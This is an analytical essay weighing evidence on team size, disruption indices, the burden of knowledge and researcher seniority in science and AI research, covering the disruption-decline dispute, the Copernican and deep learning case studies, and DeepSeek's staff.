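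*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replied in the same month, with the sodium condensate as its main example. Davis and colleagues were extending a demonstration that another group had just made with rubidium. The old index gives their paper −0.55, which seems right, while the new one gives it +0.61. The positive score is mostly a result of arithmetic. If 100 papers cite an article and only 40 papers have ever cited a particular reference in it, at least 60 must cite the article without that reference, so the score against that reference is positive. Most reference lists contain many rarely cited papers, and averaging over them makes nearly any successful paper look disruptive.

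Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of those have positive scores on the new one. The new index may therefore be good at detecting important papers but poor at separating those that overturn earlier work from those that extend it. This is a serious objection because the dispute is about which kind large teams produce.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equal numbers of references, which is fairer than random deletion. Teams were more likely than solo authors to fall in the bottom 5% of the old index, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence that large teams develop existing work. It is weaker evidence that small teams disrupt it, since a group can be over-represented at both ends of the scale, as Nobel papers are.

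Team size has such a small effect on the average score that reasonable changes of method reverse it, so it is a poor basis for a forecast in either direction.

Huang and Xie made one comparison that doesn't rely on the index. They found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, while papers from the same broad fields and decades had 2.22. A few enormous collaborations could account for much of that gap. In a set of about 470 papers, a single one with 1,000 authors would add roughly two to the average. The comparison suggests that lone researchers are at a disadvantage, but it is weak evidence against a team of five, since even 6.45 authors is a small group.

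### Whether papers are becoming less disruptive

If small teams are the disruptive ones and teams keep growing, the average paper should become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported such a decline across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023). According to *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026), the mean disruption score in that study fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.54 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.20 to 0.00 in the life sciences.

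The main objection is that the index gives a score of 1 to any cited paper for which the database lists no references. Later papers then have no listed references to cite, so b and c are both zero and the formula reduces to a / a. Such a paper with a single citation would outrank Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.96.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the data behind the 2023 study. A software bug had left them out of that study's histograms but not its averages. In SciSciNet, a free database they used as a substitute, 97% of papers with that score had no recorded references. They checked a random 100 of these against the original documents, and 93 did have references. Older papers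 were more likely to have no recorded references. Excluding scores of 1 almost eliminated the decline in disruptiveness for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

A small share of bad records can create a large false decline in the average score. Suppose the true average is 0.02 in every year, but 10% of old papers and 2% of recent ones wrongly score 1. The measured average would fall from about 0.12 to 0.04, a drop of two-thirds.

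*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) defends the original study. Its best point is that 48 of the 100 sampled papers also appeared in Web of Science, the database behind that study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The original study had excluded the other three. The sample therefore exposes errors in the critics' substitute database more than in Web of Science.

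Park and colleagues also reran the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references as a separate category. Disruption still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). This is a better test than dropping every paper that scored 1, because some of those papers may really have displaced everything they cited. Park and colleagues also report a fall of 15.5 percentile points, but that figure is subject to the problem with percentiles that Petersen and colleagues identified.

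*Nature* published a comment by the critics and a reply on 12 August 2026, and neither side conceded. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, quoted their leader, Vincent Ginis, as saying that "almost the entire decline reported in the original study disappears" once they correct the errors. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, countered that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research. The sample includes editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references because they don't need any. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they have reconstructed the original Web of Science data and that their objection holds there too. Funk says they reconstructed the data improperly.

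Both sides may be partly right. A fall of 0.082 is less than half of the original fall in the life sciences and about a sixth of the one in the social sciences, although the model adjusts for more than missing references. The critics also softened their title. In their draft they called the errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but in the published comment they claim that the errors "can partially drive" it. Some decline probably remains, but it is much smaller than first reported, and longer reference lists may explain part of what is left.

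Even if the decline in the average is real, the number of breakthroughs each year could stay the same, since INSEAD describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature.

### High scores without breakthroughs

A paper can earn a high score without changing a field. Newig and colleagues describe four ways this might happen. An author may give an old idea a new name, so that later papers cite the renamed version instead of the original work. A paper may become so famous that people cite it out of habit. Careless authors may fail to cite their predecessors. And a review may summarise earlier work so well that nobody needs to cite the originals.

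Newig and colleagues mostly suggest tests of these ideas rather than run them, and their examples come from the social sciences, where disruption scores are highest. Wu and colleagues found that reviews score lower than original research, but Newig and colleagues object that this analysis covered only journals with "annual" and "review" in their titles. If they are right about reviews, some high scores belong to papers that lighten the burden of knowledge by saving newcomers from reading many older papers, without reporting a discovery.

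Their deeper objection is that most progress builds on earlier work. They cite a study of 761 major discoveries, nearly all of which extended existing knowledge rather than overturning it. A breakthrough can have a low disruption score, as the sodium condensate did at −0.55. Even a perfect measure of disruption would therefore miss some breakthroughs that matter here, and if large teams specialise in developing ideas, it would miss more of their breakthroughs than those of small teams.

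### Teams of first-time authors

Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, found that among 28 million papers from 1971 to 2020, those by teams with a larger share of first-time authors tended to score as more disruptive. This held in every decade, at every team size and in all 146 disciplines with enough papers to test. The result is unexpected if the burden of knowledge is what holds researchers back, because beginners should then be at the greatest disadvantage. It does agree with the earlier finding that scientists write fewer disruptive papers as their careers go on.

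The relationship is very weak, though. The correlation between a paper's share of beginners and its disruption rank is 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank. The correlation is 0.12 in machine learning and 0.13 in artificial intelligence. With 28 million papers, even a correlation this small is statistically significant, but it barely helps predict which papers will be disruptive.

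Poor records could also produce some of the link between beginners and disruptive papers. If a database lacks an author's early papers, she looks like a beginner, and if it lacks some of a paper's references, the paper looks disruptive. Both gaps are likely in the same badly documented journals. Kamal and Baten partly address this problem by showing that beginners also cite more unusual combinations of journals, but that measure depends on the recorded references too.

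Beginners are not necessarily outsiders. A doctoral student publishing her first paper from a famous laboratory counts as a beginner, but she can rely on her supervisor's knowledge. Teams with many beginners attract fewer citations overall, so most of their papers have little influence, though their most disruptive papers tend to be highly cited. The result is some evidence that newcomers can do original work before they have mastered a field, but it is no reason to expect such work from any particular newcomer.

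### From a high average to the chance of a breakthrough

Suppose Wu and colleagues are right, and a solo paper really is 72% more likely than a five-person paper to be highly disruptive. It is tempting to conclude that the next big discovery will probably come from one person. But that chance also depends on how many papers each kind of team writes. About 22% of the journal papers in Wu and colleagues' data had a single author. If, for simplicity, all the others came from five-person teams, the solo authors' share of highly disruptive papers would be:

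(0.22 × 1.72) / (0.22 × 1.72 + 0.78) ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the disruptive papers would come from teams, even though each solo paper was more likely to be disruptive. If solo authors wrote only 10% of all papers, their share of the disruptive ones would fall to about 16%. Lone breakthroughs can become a smaller share of the total just because fewer people work alone, even if those who still do are as able as before.

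The same arithmetic is much more favorable to small groups. Teams of up to five wrote at least three-quarters of the journal papers that James and colleagues counted. Even if a paper from a larger team were twice as likely to be a breakthrough, small teams would still produce at least 60% of the breakthroughs. Teams have grown since those papers appeared, so the figure would be lower today, but large teams would need a very big advantage per paper to reduce small groups to a minor share of breakthroughs.

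An average can also mislead because breakthroughs are so rare. Imagine 100 papers that all score 0.1, and another 100 of which 99 score 0 and one scores 0.9. The first set's average is more than ten times the second's, but only the second set contains an exceptional paper. Counting papers in the top 5% only partly solves this, because the top 5% in Wu and colleagues' data includes more than a million papers, which is more than the number of breakthroughs in science since 1954.

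Rare successes depend mostly on how much results vary. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, told the University of Chicago that "if you want to do discovery, you have to gamble", and that most attempts will fail. If small teams take bigger gambles than large ones, they could produce both more complete failures and more great discoveries, and their average score would reflect very little of this.

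Author lists are also an imperfect guide to who did the decisive work, since a paper with eight authors may rest on one person's idea. Identifying who was responsible for particular breakthroughs is more informative, and many of the main methods in AI each came from only a few people.

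## When new knowledge replaces old: the deep learning turn

The argument that lone breakthroughs are getting rarer depends on the assumption that newcomers must learn most of what their predecessors knew. But if a new method makes much of the old knowledge useless, newcomers have less to learn, and a student may be ready for original work sooner than her teachers were. Machine learning went through this kind of change after 2012.

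### The case against the burden, and a reply

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economic progress, made this objection in *Against the Burden of Knowledge* (January 2024). He argues that new theories often replace old ones outright, as chemistry replaced alchemy. His favourite example is Copernicus. He says earlier astronomers had added so many corrections to Ptolemy's Earth-centred model that improving it took a lifetime of study, and that Copernicus made that study unnecessary by putting the sun at the centre.

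Tabarrok also argues that tools spare people from learning the knowledge behind them. A programmer today depends on a century of electronics and computer science, but she can buy a laptop instead of learning it all. New fields also start with little existing knowledge to learn. In a comment on the Progress Forum, Tabarrok wrote that returns can diminish within every subfield and still stay constant overall, as long as people keep finding new subfields.

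Defenders of the burden-of-knowledge idea reply that science accumulates explanations even when a particular theory gets simpler. They compare science to a hard drive of programs that each explain some part of the world. A breakthrough occasionally compresses one program, but scientists keep adding others, so the drive still fills up. They also point out that it is hard to improve a tool you don't understand.

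The hard drive represents science as a whole, but the burden of knowledge falls on one person with one idea. Growth in total knowledge makes her work harder only if her idea draws on several areas at once. So the dispute is largely about how neatly knowledge divides into parts. An inventor of training algorithms can ignore how factories make chips until she has an idea that requires a new kind of chip. Then, like Ted Hoff at Intel, she needs a partner.

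Complete replacement is also less common than Tabarrok suggests. Physics students still start with Newton a century after Einstein, because Newton's laws remain an excellent approximation for most purposes.

### What Copernicus replaced

Copernicus is a worse example than either side assumes, because he hardly simplified the calculations. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted the circles each model needs to track the sun, moon and planets across the sky, and found 15 for Ptolemy's model and 18 for Copernicus's.

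Gingerich also used a computer to calculate where the planets were in the sixteenth century, and compared the results with almanacs of the time. Almanacs based on Ptolemy sometimes misplaced Mars by as much as 5 degrees, and those based on Copernicus by nearly as much. He then recalculated three centuries of planetary positions from Ptolemy's theory in almost its original form. They matched the leading almanac of the early 1500s so closely that its maker can't have been using many later corrections. Gingerich calls the idea that the Ptolemaic system was overloaded with corrections "a latter-day myth".

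Copernicus simplified the layout of the solar system. According to astronomy notes from the University of Texas, his model was about as complicated as Ptolemy's and not noticeably more accurate, but it determined the order of the planets and the relative sizes of their orbits, which Ptolemy's had not.

Copernicus also learned the old astronomy. Gingerich says he learned much of it from a printed digest of Ptolemy's main work, and closely paraphrased many of the digest's passages in his own book. The digest probably reduced his burden of knowledge more than any replacement of old knowledge did.

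Tabarrok adds that improving on Copernicus only meant changing circles to ellipses, which required no Ptolemaic knowledge. But Johannes Kepler needed a ten-year study of Mars to make that change, according to the Mathematical Association of America, and his book compares Ptolemy's model with its rivals. The website Kepler's Discovery describes how he worked with Ptolemy's equant, an off-centre point from which a planet appears to move steadily. His best model using the equant still missed some observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width, and he took that error as the key to reforming astronomy.

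Kepler's astronomical system was nearly 100 times more accurate than earlier ones, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008). Students after him could learn ellipses without mastering epicycles. Tabarrok is therefore right about Kepler's successors but wrong about Kepler. A replacement can reduce how much the next generation has to learn, even though the person who makes it has to master the old knowledge first.

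### Young physicists and quantum mechanics

Jones himself provides better evidence that the burden can fall. Nobel laureates became older over the twentieth century, but Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that in physics they first became younger. The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by age 40 rose from 60% before 1905 to a peak of 78% in 1934, before a long decline. The share who did it by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable surge of young laureates.

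The rise coincided with the development of quantum mechanics, which historians usually date from 1900 to 1927. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he developed matrix mechanics, one of the first complete versions of quantum theory. Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac were also young when they did their prize-winning work, at 25 and 26.

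To check whether old knowledge had lost its value, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers of each year in each field and calculated the average age of the works those papers cited. Compared with other scientists, physicists relied increasingly on recent work until about 1935. The same physicists also shifted toward newer references during their own careers, so the arrival of young people in the field doesn't fully explain the change. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management that older scientists' more complete knowledge therefore probably gave them no advantage.

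The growth of theory may also explain part of the shift toward youth in physics. Theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they did their prize-winning work, and the share of prize-winning physics with an important theoretical part peaked in 1933, at 46%. But the shift also appears among theorists alone and among experimenters alone, so the change in the mix can't explain all of it. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified the cause. Their data cover only 182 physicists over a century, so the dates of the peaks are uncertain by a decade or more.

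These figures are good evidence that newcomers can reach the frontier sooner after a revolution. They are only indirect evidence that more newcomers make breakthroughs alone, because they measure age, and young researchers can have collaborators.

### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

Newcomers may also stay out of a field for reasons largely unrelated to how much they must learn. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

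After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Their increase was largest among the most influential papers, with about 38% more in the top 1% by citations and no increase in the bottom quarter. The additional papers dealt with the subfield's main topics, but they cited more recent work and tended not to build on research from the subfield.

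Few stars had the power to block anyone. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. The increase came mainly in the subfields of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge a famous figure.

Newcomers had just as much to learn after these scientists died, so the burden of knowledge can't have been what had kept them away. But Azoulay and colleagues describe them as new to the subfield and "not necessarily novice scientists". Many were probably experienced researchers from nearby subfields who already knew most of what they needed. They also displaced little existing knowledge, since their papers did not score as especially disruptive. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure,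 which could well include machine learning.

### What AlexNet made obsolete

AlexNet is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 2012 it was far better than its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Until then, researchers usually decided by hand which features of an image to measure, such as edges and textures, and fed the measurements into a statistical method that sorted the images into categories. Learning to design good features took years. AlexNet learned its features from the photographs, and researchers soon used deep learning, meaning networks with many layers, to do the same for speech and text.

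Researchers still needed much of what they already knew, including probability, linear algebra, programming and how to run a fair experiment. Deep learning also wasn't entirely new. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, note that people had worked on deep networks before AlexNet, but many others had dismissed the idea as impractical and inelegant.

If old knowledge lost value, researchers should have cited less of it, as physicists did in the 1920s. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. In the AI subfields, the average age of cited works fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022.

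Rapid growth could produce much of this fall by itself. If a field's output grows at a steady rate g, and authors cite earlier papers at random, the average reference is 1/g years old. Raising growth from 8% to 15% a year would therefore cut the average age from 12.5 years to 6.7, even if every old paper were as useful as before.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared 20 fields between 1980 and 2023 and found that references became younger even after they adjusted for the growing number of papers. The shift was strongest in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, and in machine learning. But citation age fell from its earlier peak by only 12.8% in natural language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, far less than a halving. Nguyen and Eger used papers that researchers had posted online themselves, often before formal publication,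 which may explain some of the difference. It is fairly clear that references have become younger, but not by how much.

The shift toward citing newer papers may also have begun too early for AlexNet to be the only cause. By 2021, older papers made up a smaller share of references in language processing than ever before, according to *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023). But in the 2000s, the field's most cited papers already tended to cite work from a narrower range of years.

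### Who adapted to deep learning

Bao and Li followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. On average, they had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off, so most had expertise in older methods that could lose its value.

For each year until 2022, Bao and Li scored from 0 to 100 how similar the text of a researcher's new papers at these conferences was to that of her earlier ones. They call a high score persistence and a low score adaptation. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of all other papers at the same conference that year, so a score of 70 means the paper was cited more than 70% of them. They then compared each researcher with herself in other years, adjusting for her recent record and for the number, status and familiarity of her co-authors.

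Before 2013, persistence made no difference to impact. Afterwards, each additional ten points of persistence was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in impact. A researcher who scored 75 for persistence would rank about nine percentile points lower than if she had scored 25. This penalty is modest, and the whole model explains only about 3% of the variation in impact. Persistent researchers published more papers both before and after 2013.

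The true penalty may be larger, because Bao and Li can measure a researcher's impact only in years when that researcher publishes at one of the two conferences. Their main estimate covers about 2,700 of the 5,359 researchers. Some of the rest had too few papers to compare, but some may have failed to adapt and stopped getting papers accepted. Others may have adapted and started publishing elsewhere, such as at ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013.

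Prolific researchers changed direction least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, though this may partly reflect the method, since two large collections of text tend to look more alike than two small ones. Large teams and teams that had worked together for longer also adapted slowly. Bao and Li conclude that successful scientists in general were slow to change, but this is much less clear when success is measured by citations, since ten additional percentile points of past impact were associated with only 0.15 more points of persistence.

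Bao and Li also argue that deep learning redistributed influence, because researchers with high impact one year tended to have lower impact the next. This is weak evidence because, when researchers are compared with themselves, a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually good one, whether or not there has been a revolution.

Impact rose most for researchers whose new work overlapped with their earlier work by 25–50%, and less for those who changed direction completely. These results come from a simple plot without the adjustments, so the exact range deserves little weight, but they suggest that old expertise was still useful when combined with the new method. Bao and Li also found no clear fall in impact as researchers got older. Experienced researchers could evidently learn deep learning, and many of ICLR's founders had already been important contributors to the older conferences.

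Nobody in the study started after 2012, so it doesn't show how complete newcomers did by comparison. Still, its results make it doubtful that the deep learning turn gave newcomers an advantage over everyone who had come before.

### How long a lighter burden lasts

Suppose it takes eight years of study to reach a field's frontier, including five years on methods. Then a new method that takes one year to learn replaces those five. A newcomer now needs four years instead of eight. A veteran needs only one more year of study, so the newcomer has a smaller disadvantage but no lead, unless the veteran refuses to switch. If researchers then add six months of essential material every year, newcomers will again need eight years of study after eight years have passed.

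In physics, the burden of knowledge eased for roughly a generation. Young laureates became more common until the 1930s, and then became less common than in 1900. By 2011, when *Breakthrough scientific discoveries no longer dominated by the very young* was published, physicists were citing older work again, and Weinberg thought older scientists might benefit from their depth of knowledge.

In 2022, ten years after AlexNet, AI papers were still citing increasingly recent work. That suggests newcomers could still ignore much of the older literature, but they may have had plenty of new work to read. At 15% growth a year, the number of AI papers published annually doubles in about five years, compared with 13 years for science as a whole. If even a modest share of the new papers is essential, the burden of knowledge could return sooner than it did in physics.

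Large language models have since made many specialised methods for translating or summarising text obsolete. This may be why Wahle and colleagues found that language processing had shifted most strongly towards recent work. But these models are deep neural networks, so they build on what researchers learned after 2012 more than they replace it. Some forecasters expect a different method to replace language models, which could lighten the burden of knowledge again.

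Jones and Weinberg suggest that younger discoverers and references to more recent work could help identify such a revolution. But these signals would be slow. In physics, both peaked in the mid-1930s, several years after the foundations of quantum mechanics were complete.

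## Team size and seniority in machine learning papers

AI papers kept gaining authors after 2012, although researchers might have needed fewer collaborators if deep learning had made much old knowledge useless. Team size in machine learning clearly follows the same pattern as in science generally, which is the fourth step of the argument. It is much harder to tell whether the burden of knowledge is the reason.

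### The decline of the solo paper

In 1990, 31% of AI papers had a single author. By 2021 only 3% did, and the average team had doubled from 2.1 to 4.2 people. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports these figures, based on 496,577 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals.

The number of solo papers changed much less than their share. According to Zhou and colleagues, conference papers increased 8-fold over the three decades and journal papers 18-fold. On those figures, there were between 0.75 and 1.75 times as many solo papers in 2021 as in 1990, while team papers increased at least 11-fold.

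Teams have grown by similar amounts across AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into five subfields. Between 2000–2004 and 2020–2024, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.5 to 4.5 at the general AI conferences, and from 3.1 to 5.1 in web search and information retrieval, which had the largest teams throughout. The gaps between subfields narrowed. A few papers now have very long author lists. One computer vision paper with 100 authors summarises a competition and credits the participants. At the top three conferences on language processing, 99% of recent papers have at least two authors, according to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026).

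Author teams appear to have grown most on industry papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers often post work before formal publication. Purely academic papers went from an average of 3.8 authors in 2021 to 4.8 in 2025. Purely industry papers went from 4.6 in 2021 to 8.0 in 2024, then fell slightly to 7.7 in 2025.

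The industry figure is shaky, though. Its standard error in 2024 was 0.78, which for 1,902 papers implies a standard deviation of about 34 authors, compared with about 3 in 2021. A few papers with hundreds of authors must be responsible. Ten papers with 500 authors each would produce that spread, and the other 1,892 would then average only about 5.4 authors. Maganur and Kejriwal also left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified. When they estimated where the unclassified papers belonged, the industry average fell to 6.8 in 2024 and 7.0 in 2025, and even eight authors is a small group.

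### How AI compares with other fields

Computer science as a whole has changed about as much as AI. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found that the average computer science journal article had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. Author counts rose in all 23 fields studied, from medicine to philosophy. Over the whole period, computer science averaged 3.5 authors, more than mathematics (2.5) but fewer than physics (4.3), biology (5.3) or medicine (5.7).

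Growth rates make the comparison easier. The last row of the table uses Nee and colleagues' estimate for science more broadly.

| Papers | Period | Authors per paper | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI journals and conferences (Zhou and colleagues) | 1990 to 2021 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 2.3% |
| General AI conferences (Li, Jin and colleagues) | 2000–04 to 2020–24 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 3.0% |
| Web search and retrieval (Li, Jin and colleagues) | 2000–04 to 2020–24 | 3.1 to 5.1 | 2.5% |
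| Computer science journals (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2000 to 2024 | 2.6 to 4.6 | 2.4% |
| Six scientific fields (Nee and colleagues) | 2010 to 2022 | up 37% | 2.7% |

The figures cover different periods and types of publication, so a gap of half a percentage point between them means little. AI teams have been growing at about the same rate as teams in other fields.

Comparing AI teams with computer science teams partly compares AI with itself, because computer science includes many AI papers. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight AI-related categories account for 70.5% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Computer science papers on arXiv averaged 4.75 authors in 2023–2025. The AI papers that Maganur and Kejriwal counted averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 in those years, so AI teams may be about a tenth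 larger. Mathematics and physics are better comparisons because they overlap less with AI, and their teams have been growing too.

This similarity is mild evidence against the burden of knowledge as the main cause of team growth. AI discarded a good deal of old knowledge after 2012, so if the burden were the main cause, AI teams might have grown more slowly than teams in fields that discarded less. They grew at a similar rate, as they would if a cause common to all fields, such as looser authorship customs, were responsible. The evidence is only mild because AI researchers also produced new knowledge unusually fast, which could have replaced what they discarded.

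### Longer reference lists

One forum writer tried to measure AI's burden of knowledge by counting authors and references per paper, two indicators used in earlier studies of mathematics and economics. The sample contained 1,422 prominent papers from arXiv and 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, which the writer chose on the assumption that their standards would change little over time. Both indicators rose in both groups up to 2023, and they rose faster on arXiv. The writer took this as good evidence that AI researchers need more background knowledge than they used to.

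A commenter replied that publishing customs were a more likely explanation. The commenter said that graduate students now have to produce more papers, which collaborating helps them do, and that expectations about how many works to cite have also changed. The writer conceded that the original wording was too strong and that cultural explanations were possible, but still saw the evidence as "a weak update" on a fairly strong prior belief. That belief rested partly on the growth of teams on patents, where academic customs matter less. Treating the evidence as a weak update is fair, but those patents cover technology in general, and nobody in the exchange had looked at AI patents.

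The average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 works in 1987 and about 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The number fell slightly over the next two years. The number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, which the 2026 paper attributes both to real collaboration between institutions and to a broader idea of who deserves credit.

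A longer reference list doesn't necessarily mean that researchers must master more old work, because much of what they cite is recent. In 2022, the median work cited in machine learning papers was 4 years old, according to Nguyen and Eger, compared with 12 years in the mathematical analysis of partial differential equations. Still, if half of a 61-item list is more than four years old, that half is nearly three times as long as the whole list of 1987.

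Some of the increase in references is probably due to extra space, since abstracts grew too, and writing a longer abstract doesn't require more knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues found that reference lists and abstracts both got longer, especially after 2010, as papers moved online and journals relaxed their page limits.

### More names on each paper

The commenter also suggested comparing the number of papers with the number of researchers, and expected the number of papers to be growing faster. That would make it hard to argue that each new result required more work.

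Li, Niu and colleagues have since made a similar comparison for computer science and found the opposite. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the average credit per author equals the total number of papers divided by the total number of authors. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average author's name appeared on 53% more papers a year, but the average paper had 80% more authors. Credit per author therefore fell by about 15%, from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50.

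A growing burden of knowledge would reduce credit per author, since each paper would take more people. Gift authorship, the practice of listing people who contributed little, would also reduce it. If three researchers do all the work and add their department head, each one's credit drops from a third of a paper to a quarter, though the research was no harder. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship is common, because credit per author fell across science even though the internet made collaboration easier. They accept that meetings and coordination also take time, especially when a team spans several disciplines.

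They also tested whether interdisciplinary research could explain the longer author lists. Papers in medical computing journals, which attract such research, have more authors than those in specialised journals such as *Artificial Intelligence*. But the number of authors per paper has risen since 1990 in all five journals they examined, including the specialised ones, so interdisciplinary research cannot be the whole explanation.

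Solo papers have started to become more common again in the past two years. Alsudais (2026) found in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* that their share of all arXiv papers fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose slightly to 11.2% in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 17.0%, compared with 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject areas. In computer science, it fell by almost nine percentage points between 2015 and 2024, then regained about a third of that by early April 2026.

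The reversal is not a result of authors adding coauthors later. Of the papers that had one author in April 2022, 99.88% still had only one after four years. Alsudais did not test what caused the change, though AI tools are an obvious possibility.

The stock of knowledge in these fields did not shrink between 2024 and 2026, so author counts can evidently change a lot for other reasons, which makes them a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The average number of authors per AI paper was also still rising in 2025, so solo work and very large teams may be growing at the same time. Future figures will be harder to interpret because arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month since October 2026. This restricts lone authors more than teams, which can spread their papers among their members.

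### How experienced AI researchers are

There is much less evidence on seniority than on team size. Nobody seems to have published figures on how the career age of first authors at the leading machine learning conferences has changed. Nobody seems to have collected systematic figures on the age or experience of research staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, either. The claim that young researchers dominate AI therefore rests largely on anecdotes and a few partial measurements.

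According to *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), the median author in natural language processing in 2018 was only in their second year of publishing in the field's main archive, and 44.9% were publishing there for the first time. The average was 5.4 years because a minority had been publishing there for much longer. But these figures count only publications in that archive, so a physicist with twenty years of research experience would also count as a first-time author.

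Li, Niu and colleagues find that about two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had first done so after 2021. They also find that roughly three-quarters of those who started posting between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, mostly in computer science. Those from other fields came mainly from engineering, the life sciences and medicine.

Rapid growth also fills a field with newcomers, regardless of how much they have to learn. The number of people posting computer science papers nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, so even if nobody had left, almost half of those posting in 2025 would have been new or returning. The researchers Bao and Li followed through the shift to deep learning were far more senior, but they were a single cohort from two selective conferences.

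Among AI developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek is the closest to a test case. Its models attracted wide attention in January 2025 and were widely credited to young, inexperienced researchers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the publication records of 211 of the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. The median researcher had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. Among the 31 people who worked on all five papers, the medians were 501 citations and an h-index of 10. The researchers named on OpenAI's report on its o1 model had medians of 338 citations and an h-index of 6. Zegart and Johnston concluded that DeepSeek's researchers were not as inexperienced as people had thought.

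That reasonably answers the claim that DeepSeek's researchers were untested, but it doesn't show that they were senior. Li, Jin and colleagues put the median h-index of researchers in each of their five AI subfields at about 10. By that standard, DeepSeek's core team was ordinary and its wider staff slightly less established than usual. The typical o1 report author did not stand out either.

Citation counts are also a poor proxy for age. A 28-year-old with one famous paper can have more citations than a 50-year-old who spent her career on unpublished company projects. Zegart and Johnston's database lists some of DeepSeek's authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, so a few of its records probably belong to other people with the same names.

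A company's success can also raise its researchers' citation counts without making them more experienced. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart found that the median had risen from 249 citations to 681, across a larger group of 356 authors. They attribute the rise partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

### Evidence that could separate knowledge from custom

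Established researchers know more potential collaborators, so author lists could lengthen just because a field has more established researchers. Counting only first-time authors would remove this distortion. The forum writer estimated a chance of about 80% that AI's trend toward longer author lists would still appear with this restriction, but did not test it.

The restriction would not deal with supervisors who add their names to students' papers. Teams made up entirely of newcomers would be more informative, and Li, Niu and colleagues have already identified them. Their figures imply that about 52% of newcomers on such teams published in computer science again within three years, compared with about 71% of those who started with an established co-author. Students in strong laboratories are more likely to want research careers anyway, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a growing burden.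 But if the burden is growing, the gap should widen from one year's newcomers to the next, and newcomers without an established co-author should need larger teams. The published rates are averages over all starting years from 2010 to 2022, so they don't show whether the gap has widened.

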